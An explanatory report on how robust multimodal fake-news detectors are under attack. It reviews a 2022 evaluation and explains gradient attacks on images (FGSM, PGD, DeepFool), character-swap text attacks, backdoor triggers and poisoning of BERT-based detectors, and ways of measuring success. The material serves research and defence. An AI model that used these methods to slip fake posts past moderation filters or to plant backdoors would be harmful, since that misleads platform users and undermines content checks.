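# How robust are text-and-image fake-news detectors? Testing them under white-box and black-box attacks

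## What is a text-and-image fake-news detector?

A text-and-image fake-news detector is a machine-learning model that takes the words and attached picture of a social-media post and returns the probability that the post is fake. Researchers also call such models multimodal because they use more than one kind of input, or modality. "Fake news" has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) define it in *EANN* as news that someone fabricated on purpose and that a checker can show to be false. Checking posts by hand takes a lot of labour, so the managers of large sites want an automatic filter.

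Researchers usually rank detectors by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test posts that a detector labels correctly. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how well a detector works when someone tries to get a fake post past it by altering the post's text or picture, or by tampering with the detector's training. Chen, Jia and colleagues tested five detectors against both kinds of attack in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022), the most direct source on this question, which this report calls the 2022 evaluation.

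### One post, step by step

Wang and colleagues reproduce a fake tweet that reads "Photo: Lenticular clouds over Mount Fuji, Japan", followed by a few hashtags and a suspicious-looking picture. The wording is ordinary, and a model given only the text labelled the tweet real. Their detector, the Event Adversarial Neural Network (EANN), used both the text and the picture and labelled the tweet fake with high confidence.

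The words go to a text encoder, the part of a detector that turns text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. EANN uses a small convolutional network, TextCNN, for this. The network replaces each word with 32 numbers and then slides filters along the sentence. A filter covers a window of h neighbouring words and reduces the window to one number:

t_i = σ(W_c · T_{i:i+h−1})

Here T_{i:i+h−1} is the set of numbers representing the h words that start at position i, W_c are the filter's weights, and σ sets negative results to zero. The network keeps only the largest value that each filter produces, so a telling phrase can be detected wherever it appears in the sentence. EANN has 20 filters for each window size from one to four words, which gives 80 numbers per post. A further layer compresses these to 32, which form the text vector, R_T.

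The picture, resized to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, goes to an image encoder called VGG19. This public network was already trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG19 outputs 4,096 numbers, and one more layer reduces them to 32 as well, giving the image vector, R_I. Wang and colleagues keep VGG19's weights fixed, so on the image side only that last layer is trained to detect fake news.

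Then comes fusion, the step that combines the two vectors. In its simplest form it is concatenation, writing one vector after the other:

R = [R_T; R_I]

The result has 64 numbers. A small network, the classifier, maps R to ŷ, the estimated probability that the post is fake. The detector then gives the post the more probable label.

The detector is trained on posts with known labels, y = 1 for fake and y = 0 for real. The penalty for a post with score ŷ is −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a fake post is about 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1. Training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the average penalty.

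Concatenation joins the two vectors without comparing them, so the classifier has to learn from its training posts how to judge whether a picture fits its caption, and it may not learn this. No step adds information from outside the post. The detector has no record of the weather over Mount Fuji, only patterns that were associated with one label or the other in training.

Combining text and images improves accuracy on unaltered posts. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.5% for EANN on their Twitter data, against 53.2% for a text-only model and 59.6% for an image-only one. On data from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, the corresponding figures are 82.7%, 76.3% and 61.5%.

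### Five detectors, one image encoder

The detectors in the 2022 evaluation all follow this plan. They differ in the text encoder and in what their designers added around the fusion step.

| Detector | Year | Text encoder | Image encoder | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att-RNN | 2017 | LSTM | VGG19 | Attention: the text output weights the image features |
| EANN | 2018 | TextCNN | VGG19 | Event discriminator: training removes traces of particular events |
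| MVAE | 2019 | BiLSTM | VGG19 | Reconstruction: a decoder rebuilds the inputs from the fused vector |
| BDANN | 2020 | BERT | VGG19 | Domain classifier: works against dependence on particular events |
| SpotFake | 2019 | BERT | VGG19 | Plain transfer learning: pre-trained encoders and no side task |

An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes words in order and carries a memory forward. A BiLSTM does this in both directions. BERT is a larger language model, pre-trained on general text. It represents each word as numbers that depend on the surrounding words.

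A detector trained on posts about Hurricane Sandy may learn to associate the word "sandy" with fakes, which doesn't help it classify posts about later events. To counter this, Wang and colleagues add an event discriminator, a second classifier that predicts from R which event a post is about, and train the encoders to make it fail. The combined objective is L_d − λL_e, where L_d is the detection loss, L_e is the event discriminator's loss and λ sets the balance between them (they use 1). Because the encoders lower this total by raising L_e, they gradually discard event-specific information. Removing the discriminator lowered EANN's clean accuracy by 6.7 points on Twitter and 3.2 on Weibo.

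*MVAE* (Khattar, Goud and colleagues, 2019) tries to improve the fused vector with a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses text and image into one shared representation, a decoder tries to rebuild the original from it, and a classifier uses the same representation to label the post. Partly in reaction to such models, Singhal, Shah and colleagues (2019) designed SpotFake without side tasks like this reconstruction. They argued that detectors with a side task depend on it too heavily, losing 10% of their performance on average without it.

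All five detectors use VGG19 as their image encoder. Anyone can download VGG19, so an attacker can have an exact copy of the encoder without access to the detector itself.

### The Twitter and Weibo data

Chen and colleagues trained and tested detectors on two public datasets. The Twitter set and its labels come from the Verifying Multimedia Use benchmark of MediaEval, a series of shared research tasks on multimedia. Its development set, used for training, has about 6,000 rumour and 5,000 non-rumour tweets from 11 rumour-related events. Its test set has about 2,000 tweets, none of them from the training events.

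Published counts of the dataset's tweets and images vary. Wang and colleagues, who removed tweets that lacked text or an image, list 7,898 fake and 6,026 real tweets over the two parts, with 514 distinct images. *Enhancing Fake News Detection in Social Media via Label Propagation* (2024) gives 15,000 tweets for training and 2,000 for testing, and *Rumor Classification through a Multimodal Fusion Framework and Ensemble Learning* (2023) lists 411 distinct images. More than 70% of the tweets concern a single event.

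The Weibo set is better balanced, with 4,749 fake posts, 4,779 real ones and 9,528 images. Its fake posts date from May 2012 to January 2016 and were labelled by Weibo's official rumour-debunking system, in which users report suspicious posts and a committee of trusted users examines them. Chen and colleagues say the real posts come from authoritative Chinese news sources such as People's Daily Online. According to *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019), they are Weibo posts that the Xinhua News Agency verified. Either way, real and fake posts entered the dataset through different channels, so a detector could score well partly by telling the channels apart.

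The 2022 evaluation first removes duplicate and low-quality images from the Weibo data. It then assigns 70% of the posts to training, 20% to testing and 10% to validation, again with no event in more than one part.

### Adversarial examples and the 2022 evaluation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a detector correctly labels the Mount Fuji tweet fake. An attacker adds a faint pattern η to the picture I, giving I′ = I + η, where no colour value in any pixel changes by more than a small limit ε. A person sees the same clouds, but the detector now returns "real". This is possible because the detector's score depends on about 150,000 colour values, and many changes, each too small to see, can push the score in the same direction. Text can't be altered by such tiny amounts, so attacks on it swap characters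 for lookalikes or words for near-synonyms, which an attentive reader may notice. How an attacker finds the right changes depends on how much they know about the model.

Chen and colleagues organised their evaluation around four research questions:

1. How robust are well-performing detectors when malicious users attack them with adversarial examples?
2. How do backdoor attacks by malicious developers affect the detectors' robustness?
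3. Are the detectors biased, in the sense that one modality affects their decisions more than the other?
4. Can defences make the detectors more robust?

To answer the first question, the researchers trained the five detectors on ordinary data and measured their accuracy on unaltered posts. They then tested them on 1,000 altered images paired with the original texts and, separately, on 1,000 altered texts paired with the original images. Because only one part of each post was altered, any loss of accuracy came from that part. They ran the image attack at three strengths (ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and, in a further experiment, altered both the image and the text of the same post.

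Backdoors need a different set-up because the attacker tampers with the detector's training. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes the detector give a chosen label to any post containing a chosen mark, called the trigger. Chen and colleagues put triggers into between 10% and 70% of the Twitter training images, gave the marked posts the label they wanted, and trained BDANN on the result. They ran this experiment only on BDANN, reasoning that the five detectors had similar structures and had behaved alike under the earlier attacks. That choice is reasonable, but it means the main answer to the second question depends on one model.

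To study bias, the researchers swapped texts, and then images, between real and fake posts about the same event and compared the effect on accuracy, without using adversarial noise. Two related tests also involved no attacker. One turned the people in news pictures into cartoons, and the other shuffled pictures among tweets so that text and image no longer matched. For the last question, the researchers tried three known defences: resizing images, training on adversarial texts, and using a clustering method to find and remove marked examples in the training data.

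### How detectors have changed since

VGG19 was trained on labelled photographs and BERT on text alone, so nothing in their training makes the vector for a picture of a flood resemble the vector for the word "flood". CLIP, a model from 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that were trained together on matched pairs of images and captions. This training brings the vectors of a matched pair closer together and moves mismatched ones further apart, so the angle between two vectors can be used to measure how well a caption fits a picture.

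Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning*, added CLIP's encoders to a detector that already had BERT for text and ResNet for images. Their detector scales the fused text-and-image features by the CLIP similarity between the text and the image, so when the two match poorly, the decision depends more on the separate text and image features. They reported accuracy gains over earlier work of 0.7% on Weibo, and of 6.8% and 1.3% on the English datasets Politifact and Gossipcop.

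A simpler approach leaves the encoders frozen and trains only a small classifier on top. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) tested every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three fusion methods and three small classifiers, including logistic regression, on three recent datasets, for a total of 675 detectors. The best image encoder on average was SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from image-text pairs, and CLIP came second. Concatenating the text and image vectors, as the 2018 design did, still worked best on average. It gave a macro-precision (precision averaged over the classes) of 76.0%, against 74.2% and 74.1% for the two methods that classify text and image separately and then combine the outputs.

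The larger change is the use of large vision-language models (LVLMs), general-purpose models that take images and text and answer in text. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these detectors and sorts them by how designers use the model. Some detectors leave the model's parameters unchanged and rely on a prompt or a small added classifier. Others fine-tune all or part of the model on fake-news data, which takes more computation but adapts it to the task. A third group breaks the job into steps, such as retrieving evidence and then looking for contradictions, and may assign the steps to separate agents. These systems take longer to run but can give reasons that point to particular words or regions of the picture.

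Retrieval also makes the detector's verdict depend partly on material outside the post. In Ai and colleagues' formulation, a search component scores outside documents against the post's claim and passes the closest matches to the model along with the text and image. For the Mount Fuji tweet, these might include an earlier copy of the picture or a statement from the photographer. The documents can come from a fixed collection or a live web search.

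## What can an attacker know, change and want?

The damage an attack does to a detector depends heavily on who carries it out. Someone with a copy of the detector can calculate which pixels to change, while someone who only sees how a site labels their posts has to experiment. Researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates from attacks with different threat models or aims aren't directly comparable.

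We can describe an attacker of a text-and-image detector along four axes: their knowledge, their goal, the stage at which they interfere, and the part of the post they alter. The last two are the attacker's capabilities.

### What the attacker knows

Many papers divide attackers into two groups. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, and black-box attackers, who use it as an ordinary user would. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge as either present or absent. When a detector is built from public parts, attackers' knowledge of it should be described on a finer scale, with at least six levels.

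A white-box attacker knows the detector's structure and parameters. They can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each input value would affect the detector's loss, and then change the values to raise the loss. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and says it is made mainly to test a system against the worst case. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats white-box results as an upper bound on vulnerability. They provide that bound only if the attack is strong, since a detector that survives a weak gradient attack may still fail against a stronger one.

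**A public encoder only.** This attacker downloads VGG19 and can calculate how any change to the picture moves the 4,096 image features. They don't know how the rest of the detector turns those features into a verdict, so this is a grey-box attack. Some evidence suggests that the encoder matters more than the rest. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), images altered to fool one version of LLaVA, an LVLM, often fooled versions with a similar image encoder but seldom those with an encoder from another family, even though all the versions had the same language model. The tasks were captioning and answering questions about pictures, so the result is only suggestive for fake-news detection.

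An attacker who can see the detector's scores submits a post and gets back the probability that it is fake, which shows whether each small change helped. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example with a text classifier for propaganda. The classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and found that changing "Despite" to "Given" was enough to switch the label to "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty.

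If the detector returns only a label, "fake" or "real", most small changes to the input leave that label the same, so the attacker learns little from them. Attacks on images therefore often start from a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants, then change it step by step to be closer to the original while keeping that label.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains their own detector as a **substitute model**, runs a white-box attack on it and hopes that the altered posts also fool the target. The attacker doesn't need to see any of the target's outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, points out that success depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. The Twitter and Weibo datasets are public, so anyone can train a detector similar to a published one. A platform's private training data would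 be much harder to match.

Some attacks use no information about the target and never contact it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts these attacks in a separate "no-box" category below black-box.

Attacks that rely on scores or labels need queries, and social networks limit how many a user can make. NIST says that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) cites estimates that sites let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day. At 100 posts a day, 1,000 queries would take one account ten days. The paper generally limits its own attacks to 50 attempts.

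The levels show what information an attacker could exploit, but published attacks don't always exploit it well. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the top label's score, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only labels. So nobody can use a white-box result to estimate how much damage a less informed attacker would do.

It is also unclear which level best describes a real attacker. Przybyła and colleagues (2023) argue that neither white-box nor black-box access fits a social network's filter. Platforms don't usually share their models and probably update them often, but designers tend to use the same few popular architectures, so an outsider can guess a lot. The paper's benchmark, BODEGA, gives the attacker the model's scores, its training data and a general description of its architecture. Przybyła and colleagues call this grey-box, although the attacker doesn't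 have the model's parameters.

### When and where the attacker interferes

Chen and colleagues distinguish attackers by role. A malicious user alters posts after the detector has been trained. A malicious developer tampers with the training, for example when the platform has outsourced part of it, and delivers a detector that works well on ordinary posts but contains a backdoor.

NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the trigger planted in training must also appear in a post. Chen and colleagues therefore include cases in which the developer plants the trigger and a colluding user puts it in a fake post.

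The two roles can overlap if a platform trains its detector on public posts, because a user could then add marked posts to the training data without inside help. But that user wouldn't normally control the labels. On Weibo, for instance, a committee decides which posts are false. NIST treats attacks without control of the labels as a separate category.

At test time, the person who writes a post can alter its text, its picture or both. Some systems also use material from other people. In BODEGA, the rumour classifiers take the replies under a post as input, and the fact-checking classifiers take a passage of evidence along with the claim. The attacker may alter all of this input, including the replies and the evidence.

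### Which mistake the attacker wants

An attacker may want a two-label detector to mark a fake post as real, to help spread false news, or a real post as fake, to suppress true news. The second aim is harder for an ordinary user, who can't edit other people's posts. They would have to repost an altered copy or, if the detector uses replies, add misleading ones.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In BODEGA, a targeted attack starts only from non-credible texts that the classifier caught, and it succeeds if the altered text passes as credible. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the label changes, even if the change is of no use to the attacker, as when the classifier catches a fake post it had previously missed.

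### The attacks of the 2022 evaluation on one grid

The table classifies the attacks that Chen and colleagues describe along these axes. Users act at test time and developers during training. "Either" means that the method applies to both fake and real posts, whether it pushes them away from their correct labels or simply disturbs them.

| Attack | Attacker | Alters | Knowledge or access used | Mistake sought | Setting |
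|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | User | Image | Gradients | Either | ε = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| DeepFool | User | Image | Gradients | Either | Same three values |
| PGD | User | Image | Gradients | Either | 50 steps |
| HotFlip (Twitter) | User | Text | Gradients | Either | At most 10% of characters |
| VIPER (Twitter) | User | Text | None | Either | Each character with probability 0.4 |
| Heuristic search (Weibo) | User | Text | Scores from a local model | Either | 30 rounds, best 10 texts kept |
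| BadNets | Developer | Image | Control of training | Chosen label | 4, 7 or 13 bright pixels |
| Watermark | Developer | Image | Control of training | Chosen label | Mark added to the picture |
| Weight poisoning | Developer | Text | Control of training | Fake passes as real | A word such as "cf" at the end |
| FGSM with VIPER | User | Both | Gradients for the image, none for the text | Either | ε = 0.1; probability 0.4 |
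| Image backdoor with VIPER | Both | Both | Control of training, none for the text | Fake passes as real | 9 pixels in 10% of training images; probability 0.4 |
| Text backdoor with FGSM | Both | Both | Control of training, gradients for the image | Fake passes as real | "well" in 30% of training texts; ε = 0.1 |

All three test-time attacks on images alone use gradients. Chen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that anyone can download VGG19, but access to VGG19 alone allows only a weaker attack than the one they describe. Their FGSM formula takes the gradient of a loss that depends on the post's label. VGG19 doesn't classify news as fake or real, so an attacker also needs the trained layers that come after it, or a substitute for them. An attacker with only VGG19 would need a different objective, such as moving the image features as far as possible from their original values. The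 grid includes no such attack. The same argument would also apply to text, because two of the five detectors use BERT, which is public as well.

The black-box tests cover only text. Chen and colleagues define the black-box attacker as one who can query the model but doesn't know its structure or parameters, and they use VIPER for this case. But Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, designed VIPER to work without any queries. It replaces each character with a set probability, picking from up to 20 characters that look similar. Its only settings are that probability and the set of lookalikes. Eger and colleagues call VIPER black-box because it needs no knowledge of the attacked system, but since it makes no queries either, it belongs on the lowest level of the scale. They considered a version that would disturb only important words, but decided against it because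 the important words differ from task to task.

The Weibo attack uses feedback from what Chen and colleagues call a "local defense model", so it appears to be a substitute-model attack. If it is, none of their attacks queries the target detector.

That leaves several empty places in the grid:

- attacks on images that use the detector's scores or only its labels;
- attacks on images that transfer from a separately trained detector;
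- random changes to images, which would be the closest counterpart to VIPER;
- query-based attacks on text;
- test-time attacks that seek only one of the two mistakes.

Existing methods could fill at least some of these gaps. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) reports query-based and transfer attacks on images against general multimodal encoders such as ImageBind. The lopsided design also appears outside fake-news research. *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser tool that detects manipulative web content from a page's image and the text in it, and tests the tool with white-box attacks on images and black-box attacks on text.

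### How much the attacker may change

Every test needs a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker can change a post. Without one, an attacker could replace a fake post with a weather forecast and claim success when the detector labels it real. For images, the budget is usually ε, the most that any colour value can change. If colour values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each one change by up to about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

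For text, the budget is usually a share of the characters or words. The Mount Fuji caption has 41 characters, not counting spaces. HotFlip's 10% limit allows it to change four of them, while VIPER at a probability of 0.4 changes about 16 on average. VIPER uses far less information about the detector than HotFlip but makes about four times as many changes, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of that information. A probability of 0.4 also makes for a fairly strong attack. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) used VIPER at 0.1 for more readable text and at 0.4 for a better chance of success. A replacement probability of 0.1 isn't comparable to an ε of 0.1.

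### Does the label survive the change?

A budget is a stand-in for the requirement that a fake post still be fake after the attack. Suya and colleagues note that the attacks in their review are judged by the errors they cause on posts or pictures that the model first labelled correctly, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. That assumption is safe for faint noise on a photograph but less safe for text, where inserting "not" can turn a false claim into a true one.

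Eger and colleagues tested whether people could still read VIPER's output. Six annotators tried to restore altered sentences, and even when 80% of characters were eligible for replacement, they recovered at least 93% of characters on average. But Chen and colleagues chose lookalikes based on images of the characters, and these were harder for people than the alternatives. They can turn an "h" into a "b", and they change numbers, which the annotators found especially hard to recover. Partly for that reason, Eger and colleagues didn't attack any systems with this set. In a news post, a wrong number may make a true claim false.

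Researchers often handle the problem by setting a minimum similarity between the old and new text and then measuring the fall in accuracy. Przybyła and colleagues object in the BODEGA paper that there is no easy way to choose a threshold that guarantees the label. They instead give each successful attack a score:

BODEGA score = label changed (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

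Both similarities run from 0 to 1, so an attack that rewrites the whole text gets a low score. The score still relies on a program to judge meaning, and Przybyła and colleagues (2024) report that such measures had matched human judgement poorly in a shared competition. They also had two linguists compare altered texts.

An attacker who does more than add noise to a picture can also change whether the post is true. If someone replaced the suspicious picture in the Mount Fuji tweet with a genuine photograph of lenticular clouds over the mountain, the tweet would become true, and a detector would be right to label it real. In the 2022 evaluation, Chen and colleagues paired the texts of fake posts with pictures from real posts about the same event, and accuracy on the fake class fell to 6.44%. Some of those new pairs may no longer have been false. The test in which they shuffled pictures among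 tweets has the opposite weakness, since a true caption under an unrelated photograph can be misleading.

### What the numbers measure

Besides clean accuracy, two figures are in common use. Accuracy under attack is the share of altered posts that the detector labels correctly. The attack success rate counts only posts that the detector first got right:

attack success rate = (posts right before and wrong after) / (posts right before)

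If a detector labels 800 of 1,000 posts correctly before an attack and 300 after it, its clean accuracy is 80% and its accuracy under attack is 30%. If the 200 posts it mislabeled before the attack stay mislabeled, the attack has turned 500 correct labels into wrong ones, so the attack's success rate is 500/800 = 62.5%.

The two accuracies alone don't determine the success rate, because an attack can also correct a detector's mistake by accident. If all 200 initial errors became right answers, only 100 of the original 800 right answers would have stayed right, and the success rate would be 700/800 = 87.5%. The true figure can lie anywhere between that and 62.5%, the rate if every initial error stays an error. Random changes like VIPER's are more likely to correct mistakes than attacks that deliberately push the detector away from the correct label. Papers also use different denominators.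 BODEGA reports the share of all test cases in which the label changed, which is 50% here if the initial errors stay errors.

None of these figures shows how many fakes got through. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 posts are fake, that the detector starts with 100 errors in each class, and that those errors remain. The same 500 changed labels can then fall in very different places:

| | Fakes labelled real | Real posts labelled fake | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
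|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | n/a |
| Attack works mainly on fakes | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 30% | 62.5% |
| Attack works mainly on real posts | 200 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 30% | 62.5% |

In one case, the filter stops no fake news. In the other, it catches 300 of the 500 fakes but also flags every real post. A platform would respond differently to these two failures, so an evaluation needs to report the errors for each class. Chen and colleagues did this when they swapped texts and images, but they reported overall accuracy for their main adversarial attacks.

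When half the posts are real and half are fake, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and so does labelling every post real. A detector with 30% accuracy is wrong so often that reversing its answers would give 70%. This shows that the attack steers the detector towards the wrong answer rather than merely confusing it, although reversing the answers wouldn't help a platform that can't tell altered posts from unaltered ones. An attacker who only wants to get fakes through can't lower accuracy this far. In the example, altering only the fakes could reduce accuracy to 40% at worst, because the detector would still label 400 real posts correctly. To reach 30%, the attacker must alter real posts so that they look fake.

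Chen and colleagues report that accuracy fell to about 30% under attacks on images and describe the detectors as "nearly paralyzed". What that figure means depends on the mix of fake and real posts among the 1,000 they altered. If the mix was about even, as it is in the full Weibo collection, the attack must have made the detectors label many real posts as fake as well as miss fake ones. If 70% of the posts were fake, a detector could score 30% by labelling every post real.

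## What happens when the image is attacked?

Chen and colleagues altered images with three published gradient-based methods: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, PGD takes many steps within a limit on the total change, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Because the methods measure different things, their results should be interpreted differently.

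### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the post through the detector, computes the loss J against the correct label y, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient for every colour value in the picture I. They keep only the sign of each gradient, plus or minus, and move each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

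I′ = I + ε · sign(∇_I J(I, y))

FGSM applies the full perturbation allowed by ε in a single step. It needs only one gradient computation, so accuracy under FGSM measures how well a detector withstands an attack that takes little compute. An attacker who uses more computation may do better with the same ε.

### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a detector whose score is a weighted sum of the colour values, s = w₁I₁ + … + w_nI_n + b, where b includes whatever the text contributes. The probability that the post is fake is 1/(1 + e^−s). To make a fake post look real, FGSM lowers every colour value with a positive weight by ε and raises every one with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes lowers the score a little, and together they lower it by

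ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = ε · n · m

where m is the average size of a weight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has n = 150,528 inputs. If m = 0.002 and ε = 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 150,528 × 0.002, or about 3.0. A fake post that started with a score of 2 had an 88% probability of being fake. After the attack its score is about −1 and the probability is 27%, although no colour value has changed by more than 1% of its range.

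Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.002 and each colour value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.008, nearly 400 times less than under FGSM.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget ε allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way.

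That last step is disputed. Many deep networks are made of linear pieces joined at bends. If the argument held, a picture and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces and that networks bend significantly more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. So the sum above shows how tiny changes can add up, but it can't be used to predict how far the score of a VGG19-based detector will move.

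### PGD: repeated steps within a budget

If the network bends, the gradient at the original picture soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by recomputing the gradient after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in a form equivalent to

I^{t+1} = Π(I^t + α · sign(∇_I J(I^t, y)))

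The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step of size α, usually smaller than ε. The projection Π then pulls back any colour value that has moved more than ε from its original. FGSM is the special case in which the attacker starts from the original picture and takes a single step of size ε.

Repeated steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked an image classifier that they had trained to resist such attacks, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The classifier got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right. FGSM lowered this to 56.1%, seven PGD steps of size 2 to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. The researchers warn that tests using only FGSM aren't fully reliable.

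Chen and colleagues used 50 steps, but their formula uses ε as the step size instead of α, and they don't give a separate budget for the total change. Without a budget, 50 steps of 0.01 could move a colour value by 0.5, half of its full range, and 50 steps of 0.1 could turn any picture into any other. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can make the whole picture grey, which defeats any image classifier. If ε was also the budget, each step was as large as the whole budget, leaving little room for the small corrections that make PGD stronger than FGSM.

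### DeepFool: the smallest change that flips the label

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation r that changes the label, instead of fixing a budget and counting errors. It measures the perturbation's size as the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, ‖r‖₂.

For a linear detector, the exact answer is

r = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

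The attacker moves straight towards the boundary where the detector switches labels, at s = 0. In the example above, with a score of 2 and all weights of size 0.002, each colour value has to change by about 0.0066, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. For a deep network, DeepFool treats the detector as linear around the current picture, computes this move, makes it, and repeats until the label flips. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the picture crosses the boundary.

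The result is a distance for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the size of the picture, then average over the test set. A higher average means a more robust model. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average was 0.0019. The FGSM perturbations needed to fool GoogLeNet on 90% of pictures averaged 0.047, about 25 times as much.

DeepFool has no fixed ε, yet Chen and colleagues state that they ran it at the same three values as FGSM. They may have capped the finished perturbation at ε, which would keep the method from working as designed. Or ε may have been the extra fraction by which DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation. Raising that fraction from 1% to 10% makes the perturbation only about 9% larger, so accuracy would hardly depend on it. Reporting the average distance to the boundary, which is DeepFool's natural output, would have been more informative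 than either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists this distance as one of two common definitions of robustness, alongside the worst loss within a perturbation budget.

### What happened to the five detectors

Before the attacks, all five detectors labelled more than 70% of the Twitter posts correctly. Chen and colleagues then gave the detectors the 1,000 altered images with the original texts. Accuracy fell to about 30% for all five on both Twitter and Weibo.

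The drop is far too large to be due to chance, but a few widely shared photographs could have strongly influenced the Twitter result. According to the published counts, the whole Twitter dataset has only 411 or 514 distinct images, so around half or more of the 1,000 altered images must have been repeats.

The paper gives the fall in accuracy at ε = 0.1 as "up to 60%" in one summary and "more than 30%" in another. Both can be true. BDANN's clean accuracy on Twitter was close to 88%, so a fall to 30% would be a loss of 58 percentage points, while a detector that fell to 30% from just above 70% would lose a little over 40. But "60%" could also be a relative loss, since a fall from 75% to 30% removes 60% of the original accuracy. Chen and colleagues show the individual accuracies only in charts, so readers can't easily tell which they mean.

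### Could a person see the changes?

Chen and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, which is plausible only for the smallest setting. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the three values of ε correspond to 2.55, 12.75 and 25.5 steps out of 255. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested most of the defences on small colour photographs at 0.031, or about 8 steps, and Mądry and colleagues also used 8. The strongest setting in the 2022 evaluation allows more than three times that. A larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change easier for people to spot (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016).

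The scale of ε is uncertain because software often rescales colour values before they enter the network. For GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, which corresponded to one step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion. On a 0-to-1 scale, one step is 0.0039. Chen and colleagues don't state their scale or describe a test with human viewers, either of which would have supported the claim better than the value of ε does.

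How visible the changes are may matter less for fake news than this argument implies. People scrolling past a post have no original to compare it with, and photographs on social media are often grainy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls per-pixel limits a "highly limited" model of real threats, but adds that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. So the detectors' failure is concerning even if some of the altered pictures looked noisy, though it isn't evidence that attackers can hide their changes completely.

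### Why did the size of ε make so little difference?

Chen and colleagues report almost the same accuracy at all three values of ε, although the largest is ten times the smallest. A larger ε usually does more damage. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a classifier whose accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% as ε doubled three times, from 8/255 to 64/255. In *SDM* (2026), a PGD variant called APGD fooled a defended classifier on 59.61% of attempts at 4/255 and 99.46% at 24/255. Athalye and colleagues treat a flat curve of accuracy against ε as a warning sign that an attack isn't working properly.

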